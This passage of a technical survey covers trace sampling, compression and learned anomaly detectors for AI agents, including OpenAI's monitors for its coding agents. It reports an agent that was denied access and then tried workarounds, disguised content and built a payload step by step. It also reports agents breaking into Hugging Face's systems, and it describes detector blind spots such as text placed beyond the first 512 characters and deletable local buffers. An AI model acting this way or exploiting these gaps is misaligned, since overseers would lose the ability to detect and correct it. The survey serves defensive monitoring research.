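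The experiment shows that Hindsight can deliver the right trace once something has identified it. It didn't test identification, because the benchmark marked the rare requests for both the tail sampler and Hindsight. In a smaller test with real triggers, Hindsight captured every injected exception until it reached a cap on data collection. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to problems with symptoms that a program can detect.

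In another test of Hindsight, a faulty trigger fired on half of all requests, far more than the system could collect, while two others fired on 1% and 0.1%. Hindsight limits each trigger's share of the bandwidth, and it still kept nearly all the traces from the other two triggers. An operator of AI agents would want the same protection against a badly tuned rule.

The method's main weakness is that the local copy expires. With 100 MB of memory per machine, Hindsight kept more than 90% of the relevant traces if the trigger fired within three seconds, but fewer than 20% if it fired after 6.4 seconds. With the default of 1 GB, the local copy should last about a minute, by the paper's estimate.

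A buffer would last longer for agents, because they produce data more slowly. At 50 GB a day, the whole example fleet would take about 29 minutes to fill 1 GB, and a 1 TB disk would hold 20 days of records. That would probably cover a symptom that appears near the end of a run, but it's too short for a complaint that arrives after two months. An agent with shell access might be able to delete a buffer on its own machine, which an ordinary web request can't do.

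### Removing repeated text

Unlike sampling, which reduces the number of traces, removing duplicate messages makes each trace smaller. For each message, the logging system computes a hash, a short code that is in practice unique to that text. It stores the text once and records only the hash when a later model call includes the same message. In the earlier example of a run with 100 model calls, this would cut the stored input from 10.4 million tokens to about 203,000, plus the hashes. An investigator could still rebuild every input exactly, as long as nobody deletes the stored copies.

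The tracing layer in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can store a short preview of a prompt and its hash instead of the full text. An investigator who finds a full prompt elsewhere can use the hash to check whether the model received exactly that text, but can't recover a lost prompt from the hash.

Most recent work on shrinking agent traces aims instead to reduce what the agent itself has to reread. *TraceLite* (2026) converts older tool results into images, which take fewer tokens, and removes text that overlaps between steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for coding agents to fix, it cut input tokens by 33% and the cost of model calls by 21%. The agent fixed 78% of the bugs, more than with any other method tested. *TraceLite* added 0.44 seconds per tool result.

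This is a good result for the agent's operator, but it doesn't measure what an investigator would lose. *TraceLite* treats most of what the agent read before editing the code as unnecessary once the edit exists, but an investigator would want that material to find out why the agent made the edit. Similarly, *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) cites a finding that 40–60% of the tokens in agent traces are redundant, but text that is redundant for finishing a task may still be evidence. An operator who compresses the agent's context should therefore log the original tool results separately.

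### Storing a template and the differences

Template compression also removes repetition, but it can handle records that are similar rather than identical. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed for Alibaba, where one e-commerce system produced 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day. The company was already combining head and tail sampling, but over 30 days, 27% of its engineers' searches for a trace found nothing because the samplers had dropped it. In one case, analysts needed requests from four days earlier that nobody could have picked out at the time.

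Mint keeps some information from every request. It first splits each span into a pattern and a set of variable values. To compare two text values, it divides the length of the longest sequence of words they share in the same order by the length of the longer value. Values that score above 0.8 share a template with a gap where they differ. Numbers go into ranges, each ending at three times its starting value. Mint then combines the span patterns into a pattern for the tree of calls on each machine.

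Mint stores each pattern once, together with a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which trace identifiers belong to the pattern. The filter sometimes includes an identifier by mistake but never omits one. Mint holds the variable values in a small local buffer and sends them to the central store if the trace contains an abnormal value or follows a rare path. Otherwise, it overwrites them. A search for a sampled trace returns the full record, while a search for any other returns the trace's structure with the variable values masked.

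Huang and colleagues tested Mint on two sample applications, an online shop with 10 services and a railway ticketing system with 45. They tagged 5% of requests as abnormal, so the samplers did not have to detect these requests themselves, as in Hindsight's test. Compared with keeping everything, Mint reduced storage to 2.7% on average and network traffic to 4.2%. Head sampling reduced both to 5%. Tail sampling reduced storage to about 5% but did not reduce network traffic. In a load test on one of Alibaba's production systems, Mint raised processor use by 0.86% and request latency by 0.21%.

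The masked traces were useful. Over 14 days of real searches at Alibaba, Mint returned at least an approximate trace every time. Huang and colleagues also injected 56 faults into the sample applications and ran three existing diagnosis programs on the traces each method had kept, using the same amount of storage for each. The programs ranked the true cause first in 50–70% of cases with Mint's traces and in 7–38% with those from the other methods. The programs compare faulty requests with normal ones, most of which the other methods had discarded. Keeping only suspicious agent runs would likewise make it harder to work out what was unusual about them.

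Templates work well for microservices because their traces follow so few patterns. In one Alibaba service, 146,985 traces from a single hour fell into eight patterns. Agents vary their tool calls even on the same task, so their traces would probably fall into many more patterns and templates would save less storage.

The masking is a bigger problem for evidence. The installation command from the date-fixing run, "pip install example-dates", shares two of its three words with the same command for another package, so the pair scores 0.67. That is below 0.8, so Mint would give each package its own template, which would keep the package name but add a template for every new package. If both commands had the same three extra options, they would share five of six words and score 0.83. Mint would then store one template with a gap for the package name. Unless it had sampled the run, an investigator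 would learn that the agent installed a package but not which one.

An operator could avoid this by keeping all the variable values. When Huang and colleagues kept them for six Alibaba datasets, Mint still made the data 23 to 45 times smaller, compared with 12 to 23 times for the best of three log compressors. They left general-purpose tools such as gzip out of the comparison because a user has to decompress the files before searching them. That objection matters less for records that an operator stores for months and rarely opens.

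*Ellipsis* (2022) uses templates to reduce the Linux audit log, with an autopilot program as one example. From the reduced log, an analyst can rebuild each task's events in order, with the arguments that matter for forensics. The reduction discards exact timestamps and record numbers, which could make it harder to match an agent's log with a log from another company.

*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected spans from each trace instead of sampling whole traces. For an agent, sampling would have to keep the steps that led up to a harmful action, even though those steps often look ordinary on their own.

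### Merging events without breaking the chain of cause and effect

Security researchers have approached the same problem by asking which events an investigator could do without. They turn an audit log into a graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections. Each event is an arrow showing which way information flowed and when. An analyst starts from a suspicious file and follows the arrows backwards to find where an attack began, then forwards to find everything it affected.

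Xu and colleagues, in *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses*, proposed merging events only if merging them leaves the dependencies between them unchanged. For example, if a program writes to a file twice and reads nothing in between, the second write adds no new dependency and can be left out of the log.

*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) relaxed that rule. In its example, a program downloads data from a.com, saves a file and then reads from b.com. The file may depend on a.com, but it can't depend on b.com because the program saved it first. If the program reads from a.com many times, a single arrow can replace all those reads. A careless merge, however, could lose the order of events and make b.com look like a source of the file. To prevent this, the method splits the program into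 two nodes, one for before it read from b.com and one for after.

The method merges only reads, writes and loads, which typically make up more than 95% of events, and leaves records such as program starts and file deletions alone. Hossain and colleagues proved that searches backwards and forwards through the reduced graph reach the same programs and files as before. On logs from laboratory servers and from a simulated attack organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, the method reduced the number of events sevenfold. A looser version, which guarantees the same results only for the usual search back to the entry point and forward from there, reduced it 9.2-fold. Xu's method, which Hossain and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, reduced it 1.8-fold.

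Even with that proof, a reduced graph can still connect an intruder to a stolen file after losing most of the record of what the intruder did along the way. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, independently tested several reduction methods, including these, on six attack scenarios and counted how much evidence survived. Some logs shrank by as much as 93.7% but retained as little as 7.3% of the events related to the attack. Xu's method kept every event that signified a flow of information, but produced larger logs.

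Michael and colleagues proposed LogApprox, which learns each program's usual file activity and discards only events that match it. It kept all the events that identified the attacks and reduced the logs by about as much as earlier methods. They designed both the method and the measure used to evaluate it, so someone else needs to check this result.

For agents, the contents of an event matter as well as its links. Suppose an agent reads the same web page twice, and someone adds hidden instructions to the page between visits. A rule that looks only at links could merge the two reads, and if it kept the first, the log would not contain the instructions. The original method could ignore contents because operating-system audit logs don't record them. A version for agents could compare hashes of the text and merge two reads only if the hashes matched.

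Agents also create more links than most programs do. Every tool result goes into the message list for later model calls, so in the graph each action depends on everything the agent has read before it. Merging events can keep all those links, but it can't show which earlier texts influenced the action.

### How far the results carry over to agents

The tail rule kept the double refund because one call timed out and another returned an error. If hidden instructions in the customer's message made the agent send the $40 to a stranger's account, and each tool call succeeded in under a second, nothing would match the rule. The trace would then have the same 1% chance of being kept as under head sampling. Retroactive sampling with the same triggers would fail too, and Mint might keep the structure of the run but mask the account number.

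Errors are also a poor sign of trouble because harmless agents cause many of them. A coding agent runs failing tests as part of its normal work, and some instrumentation records each failure as an error. If that happened in 30% of harmless runs, the rule would keep at least 30% of the data and still miss the theft.

Sampling rules that keep rare paths have a similar problem. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in one microservice benchmark, the most common 24% of paths account for 82% of traces, so a sampler can drop many traces as repeats. If nearly every agent run takes a new path, the same rule will keep nearly every trace.

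An operator can write rules that fit agents better, such as keeping every run that sends money to a new account, uses a credential or continues after being refused permission. A learned anomaly score could also serve as a rule. Hindsight accepts custom triggers, so it could use either without changing its mechanism. But each written rule covers only a kind of harm that somebody anticipated.

Tail samplers also need to wait longer when they are used with agents. They typically wait only about ten seconds for the rest of a trace, according to Zhang and colleagues. An agent may wait much longer than that for a person to approve an action, so a sampler with the usual setting would keep or discard the trace before the action took place.

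Removing duplicate text probably carries over best, because it depends on how runtimes build their message lists and not on what a harmful run looks like. Agent traces also have fairly few spans, so most of their bulk is likely to be text. In the systems studied in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one representative case, while Google's larger services often produced thousands.

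There appears to be no published test of head, tail or retroactive sampling on agent traces. In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare agent logging methods on ten criteria, none of which concerns sampling or compression. There also seems to be no test of whether an investigator can still explain a harmful run after template compression or causal merging of agent logs. Tests of these methods would need complete traces that include harmful runs without errors or delays, and the samplers would have to find those runs without labels from the experimenters.

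## Experiments on learned anomaly detectors for agent traces

A learned detector might catch harm that no written rule covers. Researchers first tried this approach on server logs, and several of the problems they found have recurred with agents.

### Predicting the next log message

DeepLog, which Du and colleagues published in 2017, learns the usual order of log messages. It strips out the variable parts, so that "Verification succeeded for block 17" and the same message about block 18 become one event type. A neural network then uses the preceding events to predict which types are likely to come next. If the actual event isn't among them, DeepLog flags it as an anomaly. It needs only normal logs for training, which helps because few operators have labelled failures.

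DeepLog reached an F1 of 0.96 on HDFS, a standard set of logs from a file system. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) tested it and four later detectors under stricter conditions. On BGL, a supercomputer log that they cut into one-hour blocks, DeepLog's F1 was 0.93 when they shuffled the blocks before splitting them into training and test data. F1 fell to 0.43 when they trained it on the first 80% of the log and tested it on the rest. It still caught 99% of the anomalous hours, but it also flagged 56% of the normal ones.

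Shuffling the log had let DeepLog train on message types that would otherwise have first appeared in the test data. With the log in time order, new types kept appearing during testing, and DeepLog treats every new type as an anomaly. On the log of another supercomputer, Thunderbird, it flagged all 40 test hours. Eight of them were anomalous, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 20%.

*Try with Simpler* (2023) compared advanced neural detectors with principal component analysis, a much older and simpler statistical technique. The two performed comparably when principal component analysis was given a representation of what the log messages mean. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) likewise found little difference between traditional and deep learning methods on most datasets when both learned from labelled anomalies.

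The way researchers label the data helps to explain this. A block of BGL messages counts as anomalous if it contains even one anomalous message, so a detector can ignore the order of events and look for that message. When Le and Zhang grouped the messages by machine instead of by hour, all five detectors scored at least 0.99, which makes the test too easy to show whether a complex model is worth using.

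In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021), however, DeepLog and another neural detector beat three older methods, including ordinary principal component analysis, in every experiment. But on the BGL dataset, DeepLog's F1 was only about 0.27 for two kinds of anomaly, against 0.14 for principal component analysis. The choice of representation probably matters more than the choice of model, as the best of the agent studies also found.

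### TraceAegis: learning the order and conditions of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads only the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record all of these, so the operator doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. The detector learns from normal runs in two stages.

The detector first assigns each tool a level according to where it appears in past runs. One of the test agents helps patients find the right clinic. It always calls a tool that lists valid symptoms, then a tool that recommends departments, and then one checklist tool for each recommended department. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, it might call the orthopaedic checklist before the psychiatric one or after it. Because both orders occur, the detector puts both checklist tools on the third level. It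 then splits the run into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry, so it doesn't have to learn every possible combination of departments.

Second, a language model writes a rule for each kind of unit. For example, if some past patients went to orthopaedics with knee pain and others with arm pain, the rule lists those symptoms as conditions for an orthopaedic visit.

Now suppose that someone has tampered with the recommendation tool. The following run adapts an example from the paper, with invented details:

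1. A patient writes that her foot hurts.
2. The agent calls GetSymptomKeywords, which returns the list of valid symptoms.
3. The agent calls RecommendOffices with "foot pain". The tool returns "ENT", the ear, nose and throat department.
4. The agent calls GetVisitChecklist on the ENT server and passes the checklist to the patient.

TraceAegis discards the conversation and keeps the three tool calls. They belong to levels one, two and three, so they form a single unit. The structural check tests whether this sequence has occurred before. The unit passes because patients with sore throats follow the same path.

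Next, in the semantic check, a language model extracts the behaviour, "visit ENT", and its condition, "foot pain". It compares them with the stored rule, whose conditions are "sore throat", "earache" and "hearing loss". None of these is close in meaning to foot pain, so the model returns "Matched: false" with a reason, and TraceAegis flags the run. The final score is only a yes or no, so an operator can't adjust a threshold to catch more anomalies or reduce the number of alerts.

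The matching is lenient. According to the published prompt, two sets of conditions match if they share one similar item, and an empty condition matches anything. A run that combined a sore throat with an unrelated, suspicious input could therefore pass.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests. Half the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, like the ENT visit. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the detector had 96% recall and 97% precision on the clinic agent. The same model without the hierarchy and rules had 78% recall.

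The paper does not report a false positive rate, but its other figures are consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged ten normal runs, a rate of 3.3%. By the same calculation, the rate with the other language models was between about 8% and 36% on the clinic agent. With one of those models, the rate on purchase requests was only 1%, but recall was 86%.

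The comparison leaves out simple methods. Normal clinic runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, while the two kinds of abnormal run averaged 3.4 and 6.6. A rule that counted the calls might have separated some abnormal runs from normal ones, and given the experience with server logs, it would have been a sensible baseline.

To test the detector outside its own benchmark, the researchers used an agent that a technology company runs to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers tampered with the agent's runs by changing the order of the steps and by replacing a link to code with a script. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 tampered runs. The paper reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but the figure is recall, and the paper doesn't report how many false alarms the detector raised on the agent's normal work.

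All these agents follow a fixed workflow, but a coding agent may edit a file, run the tests and edit the file again. Given that repetition, the published algorithm would put the editing and testing tools on the same level, and TraceAegis would stop checking their order. It would then have to rely almost entirely on its semantic rules to detect anomalies. The paper doesn't measure how much computation those rules require, but its prompts suggest about two language-model calls for every unit that passes the structural check.

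### TrajAD: training a language model on damaged runs

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector whose input is the task and the agent's reasoning, action and result at every step. The detector reports whether something is wrong and, if so, the number of the first faulty step, so that the agent can go back to the step before and try again.

Few collections of faulty agent runs exist, so the researchers made one. They took successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks, and inserted a fault at a chosen step in each. They might add a false belief, a call to the wrong tool or a pointless loop, or tell the agent that the task was complete while making it continue. A language model then wrote the rest of the run, continuing from the fault. Because the researchers had chosen the faulty step, they didn't have to label it by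 hand. Human reviewers checked 500 runs and agreed with the type of fault in 96% and with its position in 94.5%.

The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 90% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The fine-tuned model, TrajAD, had 82% recall and 83% precision, compared with 69% and 79% for Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the fault in 54% of cases, while the models without fine-tuning all did so in less than 10%. If the published precision and recall refer to faulty runs, TrajAD wrongly flagged about 17% of the normal runs.

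The way the researchers made the faults raises a doubt about these scores. One source wrote the whole of each normal run, but in faulty runs a different model wrote everything after the damage. TrajAD could therefore do well by detecting the change of style, which would also show where the fault was. The description test makes pure guessing harder, but a description needs only a low similarity to the reference text to pass.

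The dataset also contains the intact version of each faulty run. The paper says that the test runs were not used in training, but it doesn't say whether both versions of each run were kept on the same side of the split. If they weren't, the model could have recognised a test run as an altered copy of a training run.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model had only memorised its five domains. They trained a version without household tasks and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 was 83%, close to the 84% of a model that had seen such tasks, though it found the right step less often (38% against 53%). This is encouraging for new kinds of task, but it doesn't settle the question of style, because the same procedure had produced the faults in every domain.

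Many of the faults TrajAD is designed to detect are also harmless from a security point of view. About a third are wasted steps, and others are unintentional errors. An agent that steals data efficiently and then stops might appear normal to the detector.

TrajAD's input is also more demanding than it may seem. Wang and colleagues point out that prompts, responses and observable actions don't record an agent's reasoning unless the agent explicitly exposes it. TrajAD is designed to check a run every few steps, reading the whole history so far each time. The TrajAD paper gives no running time, but the total reading would grow quadratically with the length of the run, as it does for the agent itself.

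### Tool-call traffic: the content matters more than the model

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared several detectors on the same data to find which parts of a tool call reveal an attack. Some detectors received only metadata (the name of each tool, the length of its response and a short code computed from the arguments). Others received the content, which a small language model had converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

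Most of the data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks such as managing calendars and searching the web. It supplied 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 for random guessing).

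A neural network that treats the session as a graph of linked calls scored 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content. The best detector was XGBoost, a simpler, standard method that combines many small decision trees. It scored 0.975 using averages and maximum values of the content numbers, without the graph, and caught 93% of attacks while flagging 7.1% of benign sessions. Logistic regression, which is simpler still, tied with the best graph network.

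This is a problem for operators who omit tool arguments and results, as the OpenTelemetry conventions do by default. Zavrak acknowledges that metadata may be the only option where privacy rules prevent inspecting content.

The study also measured how much a random split between training and test data inflates a detector's score. RAS-Eval contains many sessions for each task, so a random split puts the same tasks on both sides. A detector can then learn which tools go with which task and treat that as evidence of an attack. A metadata detector scored 0.90 on a random split but only 0.64 when Zavrak kept the test tasks out of the training data, so most of its apparent skill came from memorizing tasks. A content detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, a smaller but still large drop. Le and Zhang had found the same kind of leak in server logs, where it came from time instead of tasks.

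A second source of leakage is the language model behind each session. The benign sessions came from eight models, but every attacked session came from one, glm-4-flash, so a detector might learn to recognise that model's writing. Zavrak tried to identify glm-4-flash among the benign sessions from metadata and could not. But the successful detectors used content, where differences in style would appear, and Zavrak acknowledges that they might have relied on those differences. There were too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to repeat the experiment with that model alone.

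On ATBench, a set of about 1,000 shorter and subtler sessions, XGBoost caught only 64% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 27% of the safe ones. Pooling the datasets raised AUROC to 0.99. Zavrak doesn't treat this as proof that more data helps, because some of the extra benign sessions came from a source with no attacks, and a detector could learn to recognise the source.

The paper discusses computing requirements only briefly. Converting text into numbers takes most of the computation, and an operator can reuse the result when an identical call recurs. The small language model also processes only the first 512 characters of each argument and response. That suits the benchmark, but events in the example fleet average 10 KB, so an attacker could put hidden instructions after the first 512 characters, where the detector would not process them.

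### The classifier that flagged 66.7% of benign traces

Zavrak describes an earlier study in which a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic traces wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. The 66.7% figure is correct, but the experiment was smaller and more unusual than that description suggests.

Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters, which Zavrak's comparison mistakenly lists as XGBoost or a random forest. The training set had 80,851 examples, of which 35,026 were synthetic traces generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rest came from public datasets on security, safety and general helpfulness. The main training stage covered only 14.8% of this set, or about 12,000 examples. If the order was random, about 5,200 of those were synthetic traces.

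Del Rosario then gave the model 30 traces to classify, 15 benign and 15 malicious:

| | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The 66.7% false positive rate is ten out of 15 benign traces. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 85%. The rate also counts only traces labelled "malicious" as alerts. If an analyst had to review "suspicious" traces too, both the false positive rate and recall would be 100%. The model labelled a slightly higher share of benign traces than of malicious traces as malicious, so there is no sign that it could tell them apart.

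The detector misclassified a routine report, in which an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, as data theft. It also labelled running tests and deploying software to a staging server "privilege escalation". But it labelled a trace in which an agent sent a password file to an attacker's website only "suspicious".

The same model had answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice security questions correctly, up from 43% before fine-tuning. This improvement evidently didn't help it recognise ordinary work.

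Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was about 90% focused on attacks. He argues that the model saw few normal workflows and so learned to associate any series of steps with danger. This is plausible, but the 90% is hard to reconcile with his own breakdown, in which general helpfulness and factual accuracy make up about 24% of the examples. He also didn't test the explanation directly by retraining the model on balanced data.

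Del Rosario instead tried a better prompt. The prompt stated that most business workflows are benign, listed signs of benign and malicious workflows, and included two solved examples. The results were identical, which is odd because the two examples closely match the report workflow and the password theft that the model had misjudged in the test. He concludes that no prompt can overcome biased training. One prompt and 30 traces can't establish that, and since the results didn't change at all, it is worth checking that the new prompt reached the model as intended.

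The paper calls the false positive rate unacceptable for automatic blocking and says that a person must review the alerts. It proposes retraining on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces, with a false positive rate below 35% as one of the targets. A rate of 35% would still produce 35,000 false alerts a day in the example fleet.

### From benchmark scores to alerts per day

XGBoost's result on RAS-Eval is probably the easiest published result to apply to the example fleet, because Zavrak reports both recall and the false positive rate. In the benchmark, 86% of sessions contain an attack, so nearly 99% of the detector's alerts would be correct. The example fleet has 100,000 runs a day, of which one is bad. At the same error rates, the detector would flag an average of 0.93 bad runs and 7,100 harmless ones a day, so about one alert in 7,700 would be real. If each reviewer checked 12 alerts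 an hour, the review would take 74 people working eight-hour shifts.

An operator under attack might face far more bad runs. If there were 100 a day, the detector would catch 93 of them but raise about 7,200 alerts in total, a precision of 1.3%.

The table applies the fleet's volume to all the agent detectors. The rates for TraceAegis and TrajAD are calculated from their other published figures.

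| Detector | Harmless and bad runs | Recall | False positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 300 and 300 in the test | 96% | 3.3% | 3,300 |
| TrajAD | about 3,200 of each in the test | 82% | about 17% | 17,000 |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 605 and 3,797 in the dataset | 93% | 7.1% | 7,100 |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on ATBench | 502 and 497 in the dataset | 64% | 27% | 27,000 |
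| Del Rosario | 15 and 15 in the test | 60% | 66.7% | 66,700 |

The detectors can't be ranked from these rows, because each was tested on different runs and with a different definition of a bad run. The daily numbers are also accurate only if the fleet's harmless runs resemble those in the benchmark, which is doubtful in every case.

An operator could raise XGBoost's threshold to get fewer alerts and accept lower recall, but the benchmarks are too small to show whether that would reduce false alerts enough. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on the 605 benign sessions in RAS-Eval could have a true false positive rate as high as 0.5% (a 95% upper limit), or 500 false alerts a day in the fleet. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 independent benign sessions with no false alarm. A company with a large fleet should be able to collect that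 many, but it would struggle to rule out a few undetected attacks among them.

A detector with a 7.1% false positive rate could be more useful as the first stage of a cascade. It would pass about 7,100 runs a day to the larger language model from the earlier cost example. That model's daily bill would fall from $37,500 to about $2,700, but the operator would also have to pay for the first stage and would not catch the 7% of attacks that it missed. Zavrak proposes a similar role. The detector needs the finished session, so the paper recommends it for audits and investigations rather than for blocking actions as they happen.

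### Harmless novelty, quiet attacks and model updates

New tasks are the most likely cause of false alarms in practice. If the clinic opened a sleep department, every referral to it would fail TraceAegis's structural check until the operator added examples. DeepLog had the same weakness with new message types. TrajAD's test on household tasks suggests that a detector with broad training can cope better, although it still wrongly flagged 17% of normal runs on familiar tasks.

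Detectors can also miss harmful runs that look normal. In RAS-Eval, attacks that altered both the input and the output of a tool were fairly easy to find, and in one test a graph network detected 87% of them. When the attacker changed only the input, the network detected 21 of 57 attacks (37%). Replacing one file path or account number hardly changes the meaning of the text. Examples of such attacks include sending a $40 refund to a thief's account and installing a malicious package with an innocent name.

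These attacks are also the least likely to produce an unusual pattern. A list of approved accounts would stop the refund immediately, while a model trained on thousands of normal refunds may classify it as normal. Zavrak mentions a different approach, MindGuard, which examines how strongly the agent's language model attends to each part of its input and reports an average precision of 94–99% on poisoned tools. It needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

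Nearly all the attacks in these tests are synthetic or staged. Del Rosario warns that synthetic traces may contain patterns that a model can exploit but a real attacker wouldn't produce. Zavrak has a similar reservation about research benchmarks. The company exercise with TraceAegis comes closest to real conditions, but its testers used two prepared kinds of tampering. None of the four studies tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

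None of these experiments tested a model update either. Replacing the language model inside an agent may change its choice of tools, the length of its runs and the wording of every message at once. The nearest evidence comes from server logs. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of log statements had changed in the latest version, and their own BGL results show how badly a detector can perform when the log changes after training.

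RAS-Eval could support a first test of this. Its benign sessions come from eight models, so a researcher could train a detector on seven of them and count the false alarms on the eighth. The attacks would all come from a single model, but the false-alarm count would show whether an operator should expect many alerts right after an update.

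## Monitors in use and what their operators report

None of those experiments ran a detector on a company's full daily traffic. OpenAI has done so with a language model that reads the work of its own coding agents, and it has disclosed how many alerts the model raised. There were surprisingly few, but a low count is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, which is much harder to establish.

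### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the agents its staff use to write software. These agents can access some of the company's systems and read the code of its safeguards, and in some cases they could try to alter that code. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's language models. It reads the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought (its reasoning text), every tool call and every tool output. OpenTelemetry's default settings would not have recorded most of this.

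The monitor looks for actions that don't fit what the user wanted or that break internal security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns the session a category and a severity level and alerts staff if it finds something suspicious. People see only the sessions it flags, and OpenAI says this limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

One flagged agent received the error "Access is denied". It tried several ways around the restriction, disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. A detector that scored each event separately could easily have missed this. The agent eventually switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the evasive behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

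Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues hidden aims of its own. About 1,000 sessions reached moderate severity, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the system.

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, or about 130,000 sessions a day, slightly more than the example fleet's 100,000 runs. There were fewer than seven moderate alerts a day. Even if all of them were mistakes, the false positive rate at that severity was at most about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. At the 7.1% rate of Zavrak's best detector, 20 million sessions would have produced about 1.4 million false alerts.

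The comparison makes OpenAI's monitor look better than it is, because any operator can get fewer alerts by raising the threshold for an alert. IT Brief UK doesn't report how many alerts fell below moderate severity or how many moderate ones were mistaken. But the monitor does have advantages over Zavrak's detector. It has access to the agent's reasoning and the full tool outputs, while Zavrak's detector read only the start of each output.

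Those advantages cost money. At the earlier assumed price of $3 per million tokens, reading 20 million sessions the length of the fleet's runs would cost $7.5 million. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its sessions may be much shorter, so this figure is only a guide to what another operator might pay for the same approach.

Less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic escaped the monitor, mostly from custom or local set-ups. This figure leaves out the agents' other work. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, which include training and testing new models. In July, agents in one of those tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, notes that OpenAI's misalignment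 monitors were not active in the tests where the intrusion began.

### Thirty minutes to clear a flag

After the intrusion, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has access to tools. The August report describes monitors that check training runs, evaluations and internal coding for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour.

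The report also says that OpenAI expects the teams who receive a page to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, even if nobody has shown that the activity is dangerous. OpenAI was working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt all workloads of a given type at once.

This rule makes false alerts more disruptive, because an unclear alert now pauses the work as well as taking up an analyst's time. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than five hours to finish one run from the example fleet, so responders can meet the deadline only if a program has already picked out the relevant steps, or if they pause the work first and read afterwards.

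The rule is workable because it applies only to alerts severe enough to page someone. If it applied to every alert, the example detector with a 1% false positive rate would trigger it a thousand times a day, and the operator would soon have to abandon either the detector or the rule.

### The expanded cascade

By the autumn OpenAI had turned the monitor into a cascade, which it described on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* gives the steps:

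1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read patterns in the model's internal activity, screen the traffic. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms.
2. A language model reviews whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If this reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent checks what the task was for, reads the available transcripts from the rest of the run and reconstructs the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
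4. For sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and records of earlier incidents, and then decides whether to alert a person.
5. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Some critical ones pause the workload automatically.

Internal coding traffic and training runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

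The fourth step addresses a weakness of cascades. The reviewer and the investigating agent both work from the monitored agent's transcript, so a misleading transcript could fool both. Network logs are collected at a different point, so the system can use them to check the transcript.

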